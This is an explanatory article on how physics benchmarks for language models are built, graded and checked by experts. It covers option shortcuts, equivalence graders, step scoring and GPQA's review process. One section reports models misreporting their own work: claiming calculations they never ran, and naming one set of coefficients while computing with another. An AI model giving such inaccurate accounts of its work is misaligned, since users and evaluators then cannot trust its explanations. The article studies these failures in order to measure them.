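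A model that sees only the answer options may choose correctly by inferring the question rather than by using a superficial cue. Balepur and colleagues give the example of an item whose options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about what belongs in a recycling bin, which takes the knowledge that the item tests.

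BenchMarker tries to distinguish models that use a shortcut from models that infer the question from the options. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models chose correctly from the options alone 83% of the time, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% of the questions.

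BenchMarker flagged a higher share of questions in two sets of mathematics exam questions, AQuA (20%) and SAT (21%), than in MMLU (9%) or SuperGPQA (10%). Luck could explain nearly all of the flags on the mathematics questions, so the higher share may not mean that numerical options reveal the answer. With four or five options, blind guessing is right 20% to 25% of the time. BenchMarker also counts a lucky guess as a shortcut if the model guesses the wrong question, and it is hard to infer a question from a list of numbers.

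A model that could use a shortcut may not use it when it can see the question. If shortcuts were inflating scores, models should do better on the questions flagged for them. Across BenchMarker's 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% on both the flagged questions and the rest, and removing the flagged ones didn't change the models' ranking. The flagged questions might be harder in other ways, which would hide some benefit, but there is no sign of a large benefit. For calculation problems, elimination, working backwards and second attempts probably matter more than patterns in the options, and all three require seeing the question.

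### Making the options less useful

One remedy is to let the model solve the problem first and show it the options afterwards. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This is hard to enforce with reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear. The Qwen3 models were an exception because their reasoning mode can be switched off when they choose an option.

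Another remedy is to remove the correct answer from some questions. Raman and colleagues replaced it with "No other option is correct" in a quarter of the four-option questions, and replaced a wrong option with the same phrase in the rest. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the phrase in 58% of the questions where the phrase was correct. In most of the others, it presumably chose a wrong option. When the original correct answer was present, the model chose the phrase only 6% of the time, so it wasn't simply biased toward the phrase.

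With this change, a solver who has bounded $k$ in the cylinder item would still have to choose between 5.29 m/s and "No other option is correct", and would need the actual moment of inertia to decide. BenchMarker's writing rules discourage options like the latter, but here such an option makes it riskier to pick the nearest value.

### Option order

The order of the options can also affect a score. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), cited by Raman and colleagues, found that models favour some positions over others, so rearranging the options can change their answers. The models it tested are now old, and the result may not apply to current ones. Position should also matter least on calculation problems that a model can solve, because a model that has worked out 5.11 m/s will look for that value wherever it is listed. The preference affects guesses. If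 a model is unsure about the cylinder item and always guesses the second option, it will be right when the options are in ascending order and wrong in any order that puts the correct answer elsewhere.

Evaluators can check for position bias by giving each four-option item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks the second option then averages exactly 25%, which becomes zero after correcting for chance. Giving credit only when all four answers are correct cuts the expected score from random guessing to 0.4% ($0.25^4$), but it also penalizes a model that makes a single mistake.

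### The case for keeping options

Multiple-choice options can settle what a physics question leaves open, such as whether the answer should be a magnitude or a signed value, or how precise it should be. This helps a model that has done the physics correctly but would otherwise have to guess the writer's convention.

Multiple-choice questions also make grading simple, because a program only has to compare two letters, whereas a grader of open answers may reject a correct formula in an unfamiliar form. But the program can still misread which letter the model chose. Chen first used a program that took the first answer letter in each response. It misjudged accuracy by 5 points on average across the models, and by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick, which writes long responses. Chen fixed this by taking the letter from the model's stated final answer and regrading the stored responses.

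## How are answers and working graded when there are no options?

Without options, a grading program has to decide whether two answers are equal, even if they are written differently. If the key is $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and a model answers $(\sqrt6/18)P$, the model is right, because multiplying the top and bottom of the key by $\sqrt6$ gives $\sqrt6P/18$. A program that only compares the text marks this answer wrong.

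### Numbers and units

A number is the easiest open answer to grade. The usual rule accepts a response $x$ if it lies within a set fraction $\tau$ of the key $k$:

$$|x-k| \le \tau|k|.$$

A generous tolerance can accept a wrong answer, as in the rolling-cylinder problem. The rule also fails when the key is zero, because then only an exact zero passes. In the nitrogen problem, the two entropy changes cancel, so the key is zero. A model that rounds them differently might report a total of 0.001 J/K, which would be marked wrong at any value of $\tau$.

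An absolute tolerance, such as 0.01 J/K, solves that problem, but someone has to choose a suitable one for each item. For the electron wavelength of 0.872 pm, a tolerance of 0.01 m would accept every wavelength shorter than a centimetre.

Units also cause grading errors. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues give the example of existing graders failing to match a response of 600 nm to an answer key of $0.6\times10^{-6}$ m. The grading rules for *CircuitReason-1k* (2026), a set of 1,000 electrical circuit problems, convert units and check signs, phases and reference directions. A current of −2 A in one direction is 2 A in the other, so a grader that ignores direction can reject a correct answer. When the rules can't settle whether two answers are equivalent, as with 415 of the 1,000 problems, the program leaves the grading to language models.

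### Formulas

Computer algebra shows that the two expressions in the opening example are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero. Substituting numbers also works. With $P=10$, both expressions give 1.361.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues use substitution to compare whole equations in PRISM-Physics. This is harder than comparing expressions, because $F=ma$ and $a=F/m$ are the same equation arranged for different unknowns. Their program works as follows:

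1. It rewrites constants in a standard form, so that $kQq/r^2$ matches $Qq/4\pi\varepsilon_0r^2$.
2. It picks one variable at random as the unknown and gives the others random values between 2 and 20.
3. It solves both equations for the unknown and checks that the solutions agree to one part in a million.
4. It repeats this up to 40 times. The equations match only if at least ten trials produce solutions and no trial disagrees.

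A single trial can miss a real difference. Suppose two equations for $x$ differ by a factor of two in a term that contributes only $10^{-8}$ of the total. Solving both for $x$ gives nearly the same value, but solving for that term's coefficient exposes the difference. If half the possible unknowns expose it, the chance that ten trials all miss it is about one in a thousand ($0.5^{10}$).

The random values are positive because most quantities in physics problems are. Kepler's third law, for example, can be written with $\sqrt{a^3/GM}$ or $a\sqrt{a/GM}$, and these agree only if the orbit's semi-major axis $a$ is positive. But some quantities can be negative. The potential near a charged sheet is $-\sigma|x|/2\varepsilon_0$, where $x$ is the position relative to the sheet. A grader that tests only positive values would also accept $-\sigma x/2\varepsilon_0$, which is wrong on one side of the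 sheet.

Two formulas can also be equal only because of a condition in the problem. For the rolling cylinder, $v$ and $\omega R$ are the same speed, but a program can't match them unless someone enters that relation. Zhao, Ma and colleagues list missed equalities of this kind among their grader's recurrent failures, along with notation it can't parse.

Rounding inside a formula is another difficulty. In one of Zheng, Cheng and colleagues' examples, the key is

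$$\frac{10^6(-1000\alpha)}{2\ln 3\,\omega}$$

and the response is $-4.557\times10^8\,\alpha/\omega$. The key's coefficient works out to $-4.551\times10^8$, so the two differ by 0.13%. A strict test of equality rejects the response, although most physicists would accept it. The grader needs a tolerance for the coefficient as well as a test of the formula's structure.

Benchmark makers can make matching easier by telling the solver which symbols to use. The instructions for preparing PRISM-Physics problems ask for a list containing exactly the variables in the answer key. Such a list can give away part of the answer. If the cylinder problem said to express the speed in $g$ and $h$, a solver would know that the mass and radius cancel, and units alone would give $v = C\sqrt{gh}$, leaving only the number $C$ to find.

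### Partial credit for a nearly correct formula

An equivalence test gives the same zero to a formula with one wrong coefficient and to complete nonsense. Qiu and colleagues designed the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score for PHYBench to tell them apart. The program converts both formulas to a standard form with SymPy, a computer algebra library, and awards 100 points if they are equivalent. Otherwise it represents each formula as a tree, whose nodes are numbers, variables, functions and operations. It then finds the smallest number of nodes it must insert, delete or replace to turn the key's tree into the response's tree. Dividing that number by the number of nodes in the key gives the relative distance $r$, and the score is

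$$\text{score} = \begin{cases}100 & r=0\\ 60-100r & 0<r<0.6\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct answer is $2L\sin\omega t$. If each product counts as one node, its tree has seven nodes: two products, the sine, 2, $L$, $\omega$ and $t$. The response $2L\sin 2\omega t$ differs from it by one inserted node, so $r = 1/7$ and the score is 45.7.

A formula that leaves out a whole term would need many edits, even though the rest of it might be right. The program therefore counts fewer edits for inserting or deleting a large branch. A branch with $x$ nodes counts as $\min(x,\ 0.6(x-5)+5)$ edits, so a missing term with ten nodes counts as 8 edits instead of 10. Qiu and colleagues give the example of an electric potential that omits the contribution of a dipole.

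The score measures how similar two formulas are, which can differ from how good the physics is. If the key is $2L\sin\omega t$ and $L$ is a length, the response $2t\sin\omega t$ has the wrong units and can't be correct. But it is one edit from the key, so it scores 45.7, the same as $3L\sin\omega t$, which has only a wrong coefficient. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores units. The score also depends on the key's length, and a response one edit from a 30-node key scores 56.7.

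Qiu and colleagues report that EED makes their 500 problems as informative as about 1,500 graded right or wrong. They base this on relative uncertainty, which is a score's uncertainty divided by the score itself. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it falls from 5.4% with accuracy (36.7 ± 2.0) to 3.5% with EED (49.4 ± 1.7). But most of that fall comes from the higher score. Adding 20 points to every model's score would also lower the relative uncertainty, but it wouldn't make the models easier to tell apart.

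A fairer test of EED is to count the standard errors between two models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are 5.0 standard errors apart by EED and 4.5 by accuracy, so using EED is equivalent to scoring about 1.2 times as many problems by accuracy. The same calculation gives 1.6 times for the weaker pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and slightly less than one for o3 and DeepSeek-R1. EED probably helps most when models get few answers fully right, but the threefold estimate of its gain is too high.

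### Language models as graders

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no written rule covers. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues combine the two methods to grade answers in their PHYSICS dataset. A program first checks each answer using fixed rules, including unit conversions. If the program rejects an answer, a language model trained to compare physics answers checks it again. The answer counts as correct if either accepts it.

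| Grader | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 38.6% |
| Rules, then GPT-4o | 58.6% |
| Rules, then a grader trained on mathematics | 83.3% |
| Rules, then the same grader trained further on physics | 95.9% |

Applying the rules first keeps the method fast, because the model checks only the answers that the rules reject. On the 2,000 test answers, the best combination took 4 minutes 37 seconds, while the one with GPT-4o took over 20 minutes.

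The test behind these figures uses alternative forms of the keys that GPT-4o generated and people checked, so it contains many more unusual rewrites than ordinary responses would. This makes the rules look worse than they would in normal use. It also favours the physics-trained grader, whose training examples came from the same process.

In the PHYSICS grader, the model can correct the rules when they wrongly reject an answer, but not when they wrongly accept one. Suppose the rules accept 1% of wrong answers and the model accepts 5% of the wrong answers the rules reject. Together they accept about 6%. A score from this grader is therefore more likely to be slightly too high. *CircuitReason-1k* accepts an answer only with at least three valid votes from its model judges and a strict majority. It counts anything unresolved as wrong, so its scores are more likely to be slightly too low.

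Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, tested graders on harder cases. They gathered responses in five areas, kept those on which five language models disagreed, and had experts decide which were correct. The test has 500 samples per area, including 150 deliberate rewrites of the answer key. All 18 graders did worst on physics. GPT-5 was right on 74.6% of the physics samples, compared with 82.6% in mathematics and 89.0% in biology. SCI-Verifier-8B, a much smaller model trained for this task, reached 79.6% on physics. A five-point lead on 500 samples is weak evidence that it is the better grader.

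The 25% error rate applies only to disputed answers. If 10% of the answers in an evaluation were as hard to grade as these and the grader made no mistakes on the rest, it would misgrade 2.5% overall. That is still enough to reverse a close ranking, especially if one model tends to write its answers in unusual forms.

Graders also do better with a narrower task. Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared two ways of using DeepSeek-V3 to grade PhysReason, checking both against 1,000 solutions that people had marked. The model graded answers correctly 89.8% of the time when it judged a whole solution at once, and 99.4% of the time when it first extracted each answer and then compared it with the key.

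### Does a right answer show right working?

Comparing a final answer with the key, however accurately, shows little about how the model reached it. The o1 calculation in TPBench that should have come to zero still ended in the correct result. A model can also derive the right condition and then give the wrong answer. In one PRISM-Physics problem, the task is to find the largest $n$ at which a circular orbit is stable under an attractive force $K/r^n$. A model correctly derived $n<3$ but then answered 3.

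An automated analysis blamed the model for treating the boundary as stable. That is partly fair, since the orbit at $n=3$ is not stable, but the question asks for a maximum, and none exists if $n$ can take any value below 3. The answer key gives the inequality $n<3$, which no single number can match. Someone reading the working would see that the model had done nearly all the physics correctly and that the question was partly at fault.

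### The PRISM-Physics graph

PRISM-Physics uses its graphs of dependent formulas to give partial credit. Each node is an important formula, and every formula must lead to a final answer. For the 1 MeV electrons and two slits, such a graph could have four nodes:

| Node | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | $pc=\sqrt{K^2+2K\,mc^2}$ | – |
| B | $\lambda=h/p$ | – |
| C | $\lambda=hc/\sqrt{K^2+2K\,mc^2}$ | A and B |
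| D | $\Delta y=hcL/\left(d\sqrt{K^2+2K\,mc^2}\right)$ | C |

The grader finds the formulas in the response that match a node. It then also credits every formula on which a matched one depends, since the solver must have used those to get there. If $M$ is the set of matched formulas, $\text{Anc}(M)$ the set of formulas they depend on and $F$ the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

$$S = \frac{|M\cup \text{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}.$$

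Suppose a response contains only C and then uses the distance from a bright fringe to the next dark one. It scores 75%, because matching C also earns credit for A and B. Counting only the formulas it contains would give 25%. Another response uses the familiar formula for slow electrons, so it has the wrong momentum and matches only B. It scores 25%. A simpler rule that credits everything before the last match would give it 50%, because it would also get credit for A, which it got wrong.

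A response that states only D scores 100%, because D depends on all the other formulas, and it would still score 100% if the lines above D were nonsense. For a problem with one final answer, a match on that answer always earns full marks. PRISM-Physics can therefore give credit for good work that leads to a wrong answer, but it can't detect faulty working when the final answer is right. Zhao, Ma and colleagues prove that this is the only scoring rule that meets their conditions, but one of those conditions is that a correct formula also earns credit for the earlier formulas it depends on.

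GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting earned substantial partial credit. It got 29.4% of the final answers right and scored 54.1% on steps. On the hard problems, it got 22.0% of the final answers right and scored 50.3% on steps.

To check the method, experts scored 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. Zhao, Ma and colleagues then measured how well each grader's ranking of these solutions matched the experts', with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. PRISM-Physics reached 0.346, compared with 0.294 for a language model that marked each solution right or wrong and 0.213 for PhysReason's step scoring. None of these figures is high, and with only 70 solutions each has a sampling error of roughly 0.08, so PRISM-Physics's lead over right-or-wrong marking could be due to chance.

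### PhysReason's step scoring

PhysReason treats the reference solution as a list of steps and uses a language model to find the part of the response that corresponds to each step. Half of each step's credit is for the formula and half is for the resulting value.

In the four-step problem of the two colliding balls, suppose a model finds the correct height, tension and speed after the collision, then writes the correct formula for the energy loss but makes an algebra mistake. Its step score is $(1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 87.5\%$. PhysReason's separate answer score weights each question by its number of steps. The energy-loss question has two of the four steps, so getting it wrong reduces the answer score to 50%.

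The grader also reports the first step that doesn't earn full credit. In one example, a car stops while a 6 m line of children crosses a 6 m wide road at 0.5 m/s. A model answers that the crossing takes 12 s, but the last child has to walk 12 m, which takes 24 s. The grader traces the error to the step that ignores the length of the line.

Locating the first error is hard for a language model without this structure. In the check against 1,000 marked solutions, DeepSeek-V3 found the first wrong step in 34% of cases when it only compared the response with the reference solution, and in 98% with the step-by-step procedure. The 98% result can be consistent with the weak agreement of 0.213 in the PRISM-Physics study, because a grader can find first errors well and still give whole solutions scores that experts disagree with. Zhao, Ma and colleagues also ran their own copy of the method on different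 problems.

### When steps and answers rank models differently

Grading steps as well as final answers can change how models rank. On PhysReason's hard problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than QvQ-72B, an open model from Alibaba, on final answers (15.1% to 14.3%), but QvQ scored higher on steps (36.5% to 28.5%). QvQ seems to have got further into problems that it eventually failed.

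A larger reordering appears in work by de Curtò, de Zarzà and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models*. They began with six small models and 19 problems from eight subjects, including physics:

| Model | Overall score | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 0.623 | 0.648 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.613 | 0.688 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.593 | 0.521 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.519 | 0.700 |
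| Mistral-7B | 0.357 | 0.427 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.334 | 0.514 |

Gemma-2-9b ranked first on steps and fourth overall. In later tests with up to 79 problems, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest step accuracy (0.716), but this was only weakly correlated with its final answers (0.249). For Qwen3 models the correlation was 0.095, which de Curtò and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts that bypass explicit reasoning.

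That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Their step accuracy measures how similar a step's wording is to the reference, not whether the step is correct. For example, the incorrect $\lambda=p/h$ contains the same symbols as the correct $\lambda=h/p$. A measure this noisy would correlate weakly with final answers even if every model's written reasoning produced its answer. The six small models were also limited to 300 tokens per response, which would cut off many derivations.

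### Other routes to the answer

Any method that matches steps to a reference can penalize a valid alternative route. In the electron problem, a solver could calculate the Lorentz factor $\gamma = 1 + K/mc^2$, then the speed, then the wavelength from $\lambda = h/\gamma mv$. If it finishes correctly, PRISM-Physics gives it full marks because its final formula matches. If it confuses bright and dark fringes at the end, it might match only B, or nothing. A solver that made the same mistake after following the reference route would get 75%.

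PhysElite avoids this by judging each step of the model's own derivation. A correct step earns 1, a step with the right idea but a local error earns 0.5, and a wrong or irrelevant step earns 0. Xu, Gao and colleagues chose this method because physics problems often have several valid solutions. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) goes further by instructing a language model to give a single score from 1 to 5 and to reward sound reasoning even if it differs from the reference.

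This freedom gives the judge more room for error. The same instructions tell it to reward "plausible intermediate results", but a fluent, wrong derivation may contain many of them. With a fixed reference, two people can at least check whether the grader matched a particular formula.

Judges can also disagree about what kind of mistake a model made. Qiu and colleagues examined the first errors of seven models on 50 PHYBench problems. Among errors made after a model had interpreted the situation correctly, at most 13% were algebraic. Most of the others involved new equations that didn't follow from the physics. In PRISM-Physics, however, derivation and calculation errors were among the three most common types. The two studies used partly different problems, models and error categories. A wrong sign, for example, can count as bad algebra or as a misunderstanding of direction, so step scores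 are better evidence of where a solution goes wrong than of why.

### Is the written working what produced the answer?

All of these methods grade text, and a model can describe a calculation that it never carried out. Ran, Ma and colleagues found ten records of models claiming to have run calculations when they hadn't. Eight were from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted to climate science, and two were from Qwen-3.6-27B. Two automated annotators screened the suspicious responses, and two experts confirmed the ten. None came from frontier models, but the search relied on particular wording in the responses, so it could have missed claims phrased in other ways.

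A milder version does occur in strong models. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem, about pollution spreading downwind on an overcast night, specifies Turner's coefficients for how quickly the plume widens. GPT-5.5 with reasoning named Turner's coefficients in its explanation but calculated with a different set, due to Briggs. A grader who read only the explanation would have credited the model with following the instruction. The discrepancy was visible because the model had to submit a program.

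Ran, Ma and colleagues also point to a case in another group's benchmark. GPT-4o had to find the order of accuracy of a numerical scheme, meaning how fast its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. It wrote that it had expanded the terms in a Taylor series and collected the errors, but its only visible argument was that a scheme using more grid points should be more accurate.

One way to test whether the working matters is to change it. Qiu and colleagues gave models part of a solution, sometimes with a deliberate error in it, and had them finish the problem:

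| Model | Correct start | Error in dimensions | Height left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 93% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 64% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3 evidently relied on the text, since one wrong line made every answer wrong. Gemini may have noticed the error and fixed it, or largely ignored the supplied lines and solved the problem from scratch. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment gave them working that someone else had written, so it is only indirect evidence about the explanations that models write themselves.

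A program is better evidence of a model's working than prose because running the program produces the number. It shows which formula the model used but not why, and its comments can be as misleading as any other explanation. In one AtmosCoder-Bench case, a model's comments correctly identified a quantity as an average over a layer of air, but its code used it as the flow at the surface.

### What each format gains and loses

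| Format | Grading reliability | Information about steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Very high, if the program reads the chosen letter correctly | Almost none; a distractor may hint at an error |
| Number | High, with suitable tolerances and unit rules | Little, unless a wrong value points to a known mistake |
| Formula | High for routine rewrites, lower when equality depends on the problem | Shows which factor or term is wrong |
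| Program | As for numbers, if the program runs | Shows the calculation but not the reasons for it |
| Steps matched to a reference | Depends on finding and matching the steps | Shows where the response departs from one solution |
| Working judged freely | Depends heavily on the judge | Can assess any route, if the written working is honest |

Step-level information is useful to developers even if it is too noisy to rank models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave four models a second attempt at a smaller set of PhysReason problems. Scores fell by about 4 to 5 points when the models saw only their previous solution, but rose by 2 to 7 points when they also saw the location and an analysis of their first error. Part of this gain may come from hints about the answer, because the analysis drew on the reference solution.

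The need for reliable grading also limits which problems a test can include. PHYBench accepts only a single symbolic expression, so it excludes problems whose answer is an equation or a decimal approximation. PRISM-Physics excludes problems with purely verbal answers, such as whether an equilibrium is stable. AtmosCoder-Bench leaves out problems with several defensible answers, though Ran, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many real quantitative problems in their field have more than one.

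## How do experts check problems before release?

A problem's writer can't easily judge whether it has only one defensible answer, because the writer already knows which conventions the solution uses. Benchmark makers therefore ask other experts to check it. These experts can solve the problem without seeing the answer (blind solving) or check the writer's solution for mistakes. GPQA relied on blind solving.

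### From a first draft to GPQA Diamond

David Rein, GPQA's lead author, describes its review process in NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a blog post. For a physics question, it went roughly like this:

1. A physicist writes a multiple-choice question and records the key.
2. Another physicist answers the question and comments on it.
3. The writer revises the question once.
4. A third physicist answers the revised version.
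5. Three skilled people from outside the field try it, with access to the web.

Experts from other fields test whether a question needs specialist expertise by trying to answer it. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* describes GPQA as a high-effort benchmark whose experts also tried each other's questions, and physicists, for example, found the chemistry questions very hard.

A question entered the Diamond subset if both experts chose the answer marked correct, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

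Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent evaluator's results page, gives accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts. Correcting the second figure for guessing leaves 12%. A low non-expert score doesn't show that the answer key is right, because non-experts would also score badly on questions with wrong keys. Artificial Analysis lists the 65% under Diamond, but according to Rein, it is the experts' accuracy on all the questions collected, before any filtering. Experts should do better on Diamond, which favours questions they got right.

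GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, and paid experts almost $100 an hour on average. Rein gives a rough breakdown of the time per question:

| Task | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert validation | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-expert validation | 3 | 20 | 60 |

GPQA budgeted two hours per question, or about $200. At this price, $120,000 pays for 600 questions, which is plausible because GPQA collected more than the 448 in its main set. Half of the budgeted time was for outsiders, and only a quarter was for experts testing the answer key. In practice, the outsiders spent over 35 minutes on each question, partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers.

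Longer expert checks quickly become expensive. If both experts spent two hours on each question instead of 15 minutes, 600 questions would cost another $210,000. Rein adds that recruitment is difficult because the people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

### Where the 74% ceiling comes from

When an expert chooses the keyed answer without having seen it, that is evidence that the question has one correct answer. The experts did this 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the collected questions might be faulty. Some of the disagreements were the experts' own mistakes, however. GPQA's makers read all the expert responses and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described a mistake. Counting these as agreements gives

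$$65\% + 0.25 \times 35\% \approx 74\%.$$

Rein uses this figure as an estimate of the highest meaningful score on the full collection. A model can improve its score up to 74% by answering more of the sound questions. To score higher, it must also match answer keys that experts dispute, so further gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. A test with faulty questions can still be useful, but scores near the top of its range are hard to interpret. This argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys.

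The estimate may be too low, because experts probably made some mistakes on sound questions without admitting them. Two specialists in the same field can know quite different things. The estimate could also be too high if experts sometimes chose the same wrong answer as the writer, through a lucky guess or a shared misconception, or if they conceded a mistake too readily after seeing the writer's answer.

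A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose experts choose a wrong key 15% of the time. The share of right keys that would produce 65% agreement then depends on how often experts choose the key when it is right:

| Experts choose a right key | Share of keys that are right |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 91% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 85% | 71% |
| 90% | 67% |

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Even if exactly 74% of the questions were sound, a perfect solver could score about 80%, because matching the faulty answer keys at chance level would add 6.5 points.

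Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. Rein guesses from intuition that experts rarely chose the keyed answer to a Diamond question for the wrong reason. Testing this would require writers and experts to discuss each question together.

Recent scores give some indirect evidence about whether the questions are sound. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond. If only 74% of the questions were sound, the model would have to match the answer key on at least 86% of the faulty ones to score that high, which luck can't explain. Either most of the questions are sound, or the faults don't prevent a solver from finding the keyed answer, or the answers were in the model's training data.

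### A faulty question that passed review

One GPQA physics question shows how a fault can leave the key within reach. It drew criticism on Twitter after the set's release, and it concerns a quantum channel, a process that changes a quantum state, for example by adding noise. If the matrix $\rho$ describes the state before the process, the state afterwards is

$$\mathcal{E}(\rho) = \sum_i A_i\,\rho\,A_i^\dagger, \qquad \sum_i A_i^\dagger A_i = I.$$

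The matrices $A_i$ are the channel's Kraus operators, and $A_i^\dagger$ is the conjugate transpose of $A_i$. The second equation, called completeness, keeps the total probability at 1.

The question was about the depolarizing channel, which with probability $p$ replaces a qubit (the basic unit of quantum information) with a completely random one. In standard form,

$$\mathcal{E}(\rho) = \left(1-\tfrac{3p}{4}\right)\rho + \tfrac{p}{4}\left(X\rho X + Y\rho Y + Z\rho Z\right),$$

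where $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are fixed matrices that represent the possible errors.

The question referred to the Kraus operators "of the given state", but only channels have Kraus operators. The first expert to try it admitted making a careless mistake, accepted the answer key and liked the question a lot. The second expert noticed the wording error and suggested a correction. By then the question had been through its one revision, so the error stayed in.

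The first expert also said that a solver could find the answer by elimination, without the calculation. For example, the output of a channel must be linear in $\rho$, so a formula that contains $\rho^2$ can't be right. The weights must also add up to 1, as they do above, where $(1-3p/4) + 3(p/4) = 1$. If the weight on the last three terms were $p/3$ instead, the total would be $1+p/4$. A solver who tests the options this way doesn't need the stem's description of the operators, so a mistake there wouldn't mislead them. A physicist who wrote to Rein after the release had used these two tests, linearity and completeness, to confirm the key.

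According to Rein, the stem also had the wrong Kraus operator, $A_0 = \sqrt{1-3p/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{3/4-3p/4}$. This correction looks reversed. At $p=0$ there is no noise, so $A_0$ should equal 1. The first expression gives 1, but the second gives about 0.87.

If the question had been open-answer, solvers would have had to use the operators in the stem. A wrong operator would have led them to an answer that didn't match the key, and the experts would probably have noticed.

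### What two agreeing experts prove

Suppose that 80% of the keys in a new collection are right. Each expert chooses a right key 85% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, and the experts' mistakes are independent. These values are only illustrative. If both experts choose the key, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.85^2}{0.8 \times 0.85^2 + 0.2 \times 0.15^2} = 99.2\%.$$

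The same calculation covers the other outcomes:

| Experts who choose the key | Share of questions | Chance that the key is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58% | 99% |
| One | 26% | 80% |
| Neither | 16% | 11% |

When one expert agrees with the answer key and the other doesn't, their verdicts cancel out and the chance that the key is correct stays at 80%. This supports Diamond's stricter treatment of split verdicts. If the dissenting expert demonstrably made a mistake, that verdict no longer counts against the key, and the other expert's agreement raises the chance to 96%.

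But experts' mistakes are rarely independent. Both experts may have learned the same misconception, or both may have eliminated options without noticing a fault in the stem. Suppose that when the first expert chooses a wrong key, the second does the same 60% of the time. In the formula, $0.15^2$ becomes $0.15 \times 0.6$, and the chance that an approved question's key is right falls from 99.2% to 97%. In a set of 198 questions, that means about six wrong keys instead of one or two.

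Requiring agreement also removes good questions. If the experts work independently, the rule keeps only 58 of the 80 sound questions in a collection of 100. The 22 it discards are probably harder than average, because at least one expert missed each of them. The remaining questions have more reliable answer keys but are easier for experts.

Blind solving gives stronger evidence for open-answer problems than for multiple-choice ones, because two people are much less likely to arrive at the same wrong formula than to pick the same wrong letter. If an expert reproduces a wrong open-answer key only 2% of the time, a single match raises the chance that the key is right from 80% to 99.4%. Reading a solution gives much weaker evidence if the reader tends to accept what it says. Approval from a reader who accepts 98% of right keys and 50% of wrong ones raises the chance from 80% to only 89%.

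### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in the *Nature* paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they selected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump leading models. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers, who narrowed them to about 6,000 candidates. The 2,500 public questions and a private set came from these candidates.

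Every question in *Humanity's Last Exam* came with a detailed solution. In the first round, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored the question and suggested improvements. According to the instructions printed in the paper, a review takes about three to five minutes. Reviewers should check whether the answer makes sense, but they may skip this if they lack the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

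The 0-to-5 rating scale mostly measures difficulty, originality and the need for revision. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if they doubted its answer, but a hard, original question with a subtly wrong answer could still get the top rating. In the second round, organizers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the best questions using the first-round feedback.

Reviewers can easily miss an unstated assumption in a short review. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a question that uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of load cycles it survives. The question doesn't give the maximum number of cycles, which the solver needs. The answer key uses $10^7$, but $10^6$ is an equally standard choice. If the exponent were −0.1, the two choices would give stresses that differ by 26%. A reviewer who reads the solution sees a reasonable assumption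 followed by a correct calculation. But a solver who hadn't seen it and chose $10^6$ would get a different answer, which would show that the question is missing a value.

Before release, the makers recruited students from top US universities to solve samples of the questions in full, in two main audits of 200 questions each. The first audit revealed common types of imprecise question, such as open-ended questions and those that relied on rounded numbers. The makers then removed or revised similar questions throughout the set and audited a new sample.

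The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions, or about 385 of the 2,500. With a sample of 200, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. The estimate covers all subjects, so the rate for physics could be quite different.

The estimate also depends on how the auditors settled disagreements. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, 25% would have counted as disputed if one expert's dissent were enough, but only 18% did after several reviewers and the question's author had given their views. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the answer. Such discussions keep sound questions from being counted as disputed, but they may also let an author persuade reviewers to accept a wrong answer.

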